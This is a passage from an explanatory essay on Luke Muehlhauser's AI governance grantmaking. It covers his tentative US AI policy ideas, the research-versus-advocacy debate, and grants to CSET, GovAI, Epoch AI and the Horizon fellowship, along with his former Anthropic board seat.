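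- convince more people at the top AI companies in democracies that very advanced AI poses massive risks
- increase US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
- improve coordination among the leading AI companies
- reduce the odds of a conflict between great powers

Respondents saw plausible ways for every goal to backfire, but mostly agreed that some were good on balance. This was more agreement than Muehlhauser had reported a year earlier. The survey is better evidence of that agreement than of what would work. The question assumed a careful funder, so a goal's popularity does not mean that just anyone should pursue it. The researchers also left out field-building and most forecasting work, so the results don't show how those activities compare with policy goals. One reader thought a survey was the wrong method and wanted someone to reason carefully backwards from the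 outcomes to avoid.

The timing was also unlucky, because the researchers finished just before the release of ChatGPT, which greatly increased public and political interest in AI. Aird had been surprised by how much interest respondents showed in advocacy, but he thought it would have seemed less surprising by the time of the podcast.

### Twelve policy ideas

In April 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), the kind of list he had lacked in 2020. He wrote that the US generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

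Several of his ideas concern "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The government would require a licence to develop one and would control its export. Developers would have to protect it from theft and let an independent auditor take part in testing it. The government would also track the most advanced chips, require security features on them, license large clusters of them, and make sure that a cluster could be shut down quickly in an emergency. His other ideas cover research funding, incident reports, clearer liability for harm, and an antitrust exception so that companies could cooperate on safety.

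This was a real but cautious change from 2020. He warned that any of the ideas might do more harm than good and that none was ready to become law. He also said none was original to him. He was speaking for himself, not for Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, an AI company the rules would affect. He sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares.

He still considered sign uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a policy would do good or harm. A year earlier he had weakly favoured US subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research, but he now weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. He also preferred rules that would let governments slow AI down in the most dangerous period over rules that would only slow it down now.

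People with different views about the role of government objected to the list. One critic read the requirement for security features on chips as a step towards total surveillance of computing, and expected it to drive a lot of activity underground. Muehlhauser had written that such features could monitor chips without leaking sensitive information, but he also wanted them to allow a remote shutdown, so the worry about government power is reasonable.

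Some of the ideas resemble later laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office and exempts the reports from public-records requests. Muehlhauser's proposal would similarly have let regulators keep many reports confidential. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a licence to train a frontier model.

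In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced closed models, but it abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

These similarities do not show that Muehlhauser influenced the laws. He took his ideas from other people, and incident reporting already existed in aviation and for data breaches.

### Research or advocacy?

Once Muehlhauser had a list of promising policies, putting research so far ahead of advocacy became harder to justify. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made this argument in a series of posts in 2025. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. Researchers had already proposed good policies, he wrote, but nobody was turning them into bills and taking them to legislators, and he gave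 eleven examples.

He blamed the backgrounds of the people who chose the grants. From public profiles, he counted staff with political experience at five funders, including Open Philanthropy. Someone needed several years of work in politics or government, including some direct advocacy, to count fully. He gave partial weight to people with less experience:

| | People | Weight | Equivalent experts |
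|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Close calls | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Some incidental experience | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Total | 16 | | 5 |

He used a similar method to count the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers, almost four for every political expert. The exact ratio depends on debatable choices, such as counting some recent graduates as researchers and not counting policy research at a Washington think tank as advocacy experience. But one clear expert across five funders is very few on any reasonable definition.

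Green-Lowe also criticised how funders judged applications. He wanted written scoring criteria like those of many traditional foundations, with room for exceptions. Without them, he argued, people tend to fund whatever feels comfortable. He cited a 2011 passage by Muehlhauser about how rarely people use the rational parts of their minds. One grantmaker replied that applicants would game the criteria, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings.

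He had a stake in the argument because Open Philanthropy had turned down his group. In its email to him, the funder praised the group's policy thinking but doubted its political skill. It also said it set an especially high bar for the type of nonprofit that can lobby freely, partly because donations to such groups get worse tax treatment.

In November 2024, before Green-Lowe's posts appeared, Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that most of his team's AI funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than to advocacy for specific measures. His reason, as in 2020, was great uncertainty about the size of the risks, their timing and the remedies. His staff spent almost no time on advocacy, but they funded many groups that did, some of which campaigned for opposite policies. Several of the groups regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading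 AI companies opposed.

Muehlhauser largely agreed with Green-Lowe about where the money went, but his reason for it was uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm. That uncertainty would lead to the same choices whoever worked for the funders, so Green-Lowe's staff count cannot show that staff backgrounds caused those choices. Muehlhauser and Green-Lowe mainly differ on whether anyone knows enough about which policies would help. Muehlhauser's position was strong in 2020, when he had no list of goals. It was weaker after 2023, when he had twelve ideas, although he still regarded them as tentative.

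He weakened it further in December 2024 by writing that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he also argued that public advocacy could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had done little visible damage, and that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working quietly for years. His examples included export controls on chips and the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act.

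Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that this quiet work might have done more harm than good. He thought the export controls were driving an arms race with China, and that people working behind closed doors often could not be open about their motives. He stressed that he was not confident about this, but his objection shows that it can be unclear whether quiet work helps or harms, as it can be with campaigns.

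Habryka also pointed out that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, limited the funder's choices. It supplied most of the funder's money and did not want to pay for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser confirmed this, but said that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors and that good projects were scarcer than money. Habryka doubted that good projects were so scarce, because he thought Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do the work. Good Ventures later agreed to consider a wider range of these projects.

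Green-Lowe sent drafts of two of his posts to the five funders before publishing them. Several people corrected details, but he wrote that none had resolved his main complaints. Muehlhauser has since defended hiring inexperienced staff, though not in reply to Green-Lowe. He wrote as lukeprog, after his employer was renamed Coefficient Giving, that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. He said that within 18 months, four such hires on his team had moved a great deal of money and contributed to its strategy. This is evidence that they could do the job quickly, but it doesn't show whether they could judge a lobbying campaign.

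In the same discussion, he expected most of the extra staff time from a new round of hiring to go into "active grantmaking" and developing strategy for particular areas, such as information security. In active grantmaking, the team identifies a gap, outlines an organisation to fill it and looks for someone to found it.

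## The institutions and careers that the grants built

Before he had much money to direct, Muehlhauser studied how earlier donors had built new fields. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) covers cases he chose because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016 and had helpful written histories. He looked at most of them quickly and examined only bioethics fairly thoroughly.

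### Lessons from older fields

American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Starting in the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions full time, and foundations funded places for them to work. Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

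When government commissions and courts wanted experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready, and they influenced early laws and rulings that still matter. They also wrote the textbooks. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. He thought the funders of bioethics had also been lucky, because their early efforts had such a large effect.

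Some of the other cases were less encouraging. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought public support before doing much scientific work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thought the resulting hostility had plausibly stunted both fields. MIRI had also put outreach before research until 2013. Neoliberalism succeeded after donors had funded its ideas for decades, but those ideas also benefited large companies and their owners, who could afford to keep funding them.

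This is weak evidence for saying "often", because Muehlhauser chose cases partly for the sources available on them, and historians probably write more about fields that succeed. Still, the bioethics case shows that a few well-funded centres can matter a great deal if they exist before governments start looking for advice.

### A think tank and a training ground

Public records link Muehlhauser personally to only some of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants. The table lists the main grants to four recipients. The grant investigator is the staff member who examines a possible grant and recommends it.

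| Recipient | Date | Amount | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Muehlhauser |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | Muehlhauser |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | May 2020 | $450,000 | Not named; a committee set the amount |
| GovAI | After May 2020 | $2.54 million over two years | Not named |
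| Technology policy fellowship | January 2022 | $2.87 million | Not named |
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | $1.96 million | Not named |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68 million over three years | Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser |

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, is the clearest example of an institution Muehlhauser helped create. When it explained its first grant to CSET, Open Philanthropy argued that national security officials often confuse technological superiority with security, even though superiority does not prevent accidents and racing for it can make them more likely. It also expected demands for government action on AI to grow more frequent, and wanted good advice to be available when they did. This resembles the bioethics story, though Open Philanthropy did not cite the case studies.

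Much of the credit for CSET belongs to Jason Matheny, its first director, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. He assembled the founding team, which included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst. Open Philanthropy worried that the grant might be premature or might lead to harmful early regulation. It also considered Matheny so important that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It kept funding CSET after he left for the Biden White House. He later became chief executive of the research organisation RAND.

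CSET reported the 2021 grant as $42 million, slightly more than the funder's figure, and put its total funding since 2019 at over $100 million. Nearly all of its money came from Open Philanthropy, according to Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), a Politico investigation. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3 million in 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity. A CSET spokesperson told Bordelon that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

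CSET's staff had access to policymakers. In 2023, Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, testified before a Senate panel about AI's long-term risks. But it is much harder to tell whether officials made better decisions because CSET existed.

GovAI began at Oxford around 2016, and Muehlhauser did not found it. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* attributes the size of the 2020 grant to a committee's combined judgments. The money was for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Open Philanthropy made the later grant to build up the field, and it paid for research and for training newcomers.

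GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports spending of $11.9 million, almost double the previous year's, and a full-time staff of 40. GovAI names Coefficient Giving first among its funders, alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and individual donors, but does not publish how much of its funding each provides. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Muehlhauser had cited as an example of progress through quiet work.

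GovAI's research includes Luca Righetti's attempt to estimate bioterrorism risk from AI models' test results. He considered a scenario in which AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Reviewers' middle estimates were similar, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

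The training programme is closer to what Muehlhauser wanted to fund. GovAI reports 81 three-month fellows in 2025 (74 according to its director's letter) and 18,000 applications. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. That share is high, but GovAI accepts about one applicant in 220, so its fellows might well have found such jobs anyway.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and publishes data on them. It aims to give the public and governments a clearer picture of where the technology is heading.

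Epoch AI started in April 2022, and its *Epoch Impact Report 2022* lists only one source of funding, $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI has remained almost as dependent on Open Philanthropy since then. The donations with stated amounts in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $50.1 million, of which about $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Open Philanthropy under its old and new names. These figures exclude income from contracts with companies and governments.

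The 2026 renewal will more than double the funder's previous four years of support. Epoch AI plans to use it to roughly triple its capacity and add work on the economics of AI.

Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, which fits Muehlhauser's preference for research while the right policies are unclear. It has advised the EU's AI Office and a British government department. But it also developed FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, with OpenAI, and it acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI. Its staff disagree about whether that would be good for the world. So even with a grant for neutral data, there is some uncertainty about whether it does good or harm, which Muehlhauser hoped research would reduce.

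### The fellowship and the Politico investigation

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship that would place people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It planned for most fellows to train part time for eight weeks and then look for a host with the programme's help. Those going to Congress would train full time for three weeks. Open Philanthropy lists 15 fellows in the 2022 cohort, five of them in government, including one in Senator Martin Heinrich's office. The grant averages about $191,000 per fellow, including training and other costs.

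The fellowship's organisers worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that the programme had more than 50 fellows and a 100% placement rate, and that no graduate had left policy and public service. A later Horizon job advert mentions more than 100 fellows.

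The placement rate is less impressive than it sounds if Horizon kept its original rules, under which applicants officially became fellows only after finding a host. The fellows' record of staying in policy is better evidence, although people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy.

Horizon's current dependence on Coefficient Giving is unclear. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage money for donors whom the filings do not identify.

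In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Horizon fellows worked for Heinrich and two other senators leading on AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Critics made three main charges:

- Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.
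- Raji also argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy.
- Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows work on laws that might benefit their backers.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He also argued that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones.

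The reply about screening is only partly convincing. According to a 2022 document, the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. Raji and Levine could both be right about licensing, because a licence could cost the leading companies money and still keep out rivals who want to build equally capable models. The companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to require licences, while an Anthropic co-founder opposed them.

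Bordelon showed that the fellows were close to important decisions, but did not identify any measure against nearer-term harms that they had blocked. The concern about disclosure is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy had published the first cohort's names, hosts and cost, but Levine would not say how much it had spent on fellows since, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

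### The Anthropic board seat

Muehlhauser was one of the ties that Bordelon described, because he was one of four directors of Anthropic while he funded groups that sought to influence AI regulation. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had also invested in the company. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy. These answers deal with personal profit, but a director owes loyalty to the company even if it doesn't pay him.

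Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024. Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said the seat conflicted with that work, including its policy advocacy.

Some people who worried about AI risk thought he should have stayed on Anthropic's board. One critic saw no conflict between being a director and supporting strong regulation, and argued that if there was one, something was wrong at Anthropic. Another thought that the board seat was more important than his job at Open Philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy could easily have replaced him with someone who held similar views. A third pointed out that control of his seat would pass that July to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. He may therefore have given up only a couple of months on the board, unless the trust would have kept him.

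Questions about closeness to Anthropic continued after his departure. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to handle much of the new wealth from the AI companies' share sales. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." If Anthropic's staff give heavily through Coefficient Giving, its funding for AI oversight will depend partly on money from a company that needs oversight.

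### More money than grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. These totals include commitments such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, so they do not measure Muehlhauser's governance portfolio.

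The funder now typically requires active approval from only one person besides a grant's main investigator, which gives individual grantmakers more influence. Through a new programme, Project Tailwind, it is looking for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations.

Staff time remains scarce. In May 2026 the funder's AI teams appealed for applicants, estimating that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. They warned that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

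One commenter found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't copy that method if it works.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still have a funding gap because it wants other donors, its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or staff have yet to examine its request. He added that finding founders takes far more time than answering applications. The unexamined requests support his claim of a shortage, but they also support the commenter's case for a quicker method, at least for groups the funder already knows well.

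Muehlhauser has handed over a large part of his job. In July 2026, Caleb Watney took charge of Coefficient Giving's work on US AI policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported early on. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser helped recruit him for the role and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". The team may still make some US policy grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually handle them all.
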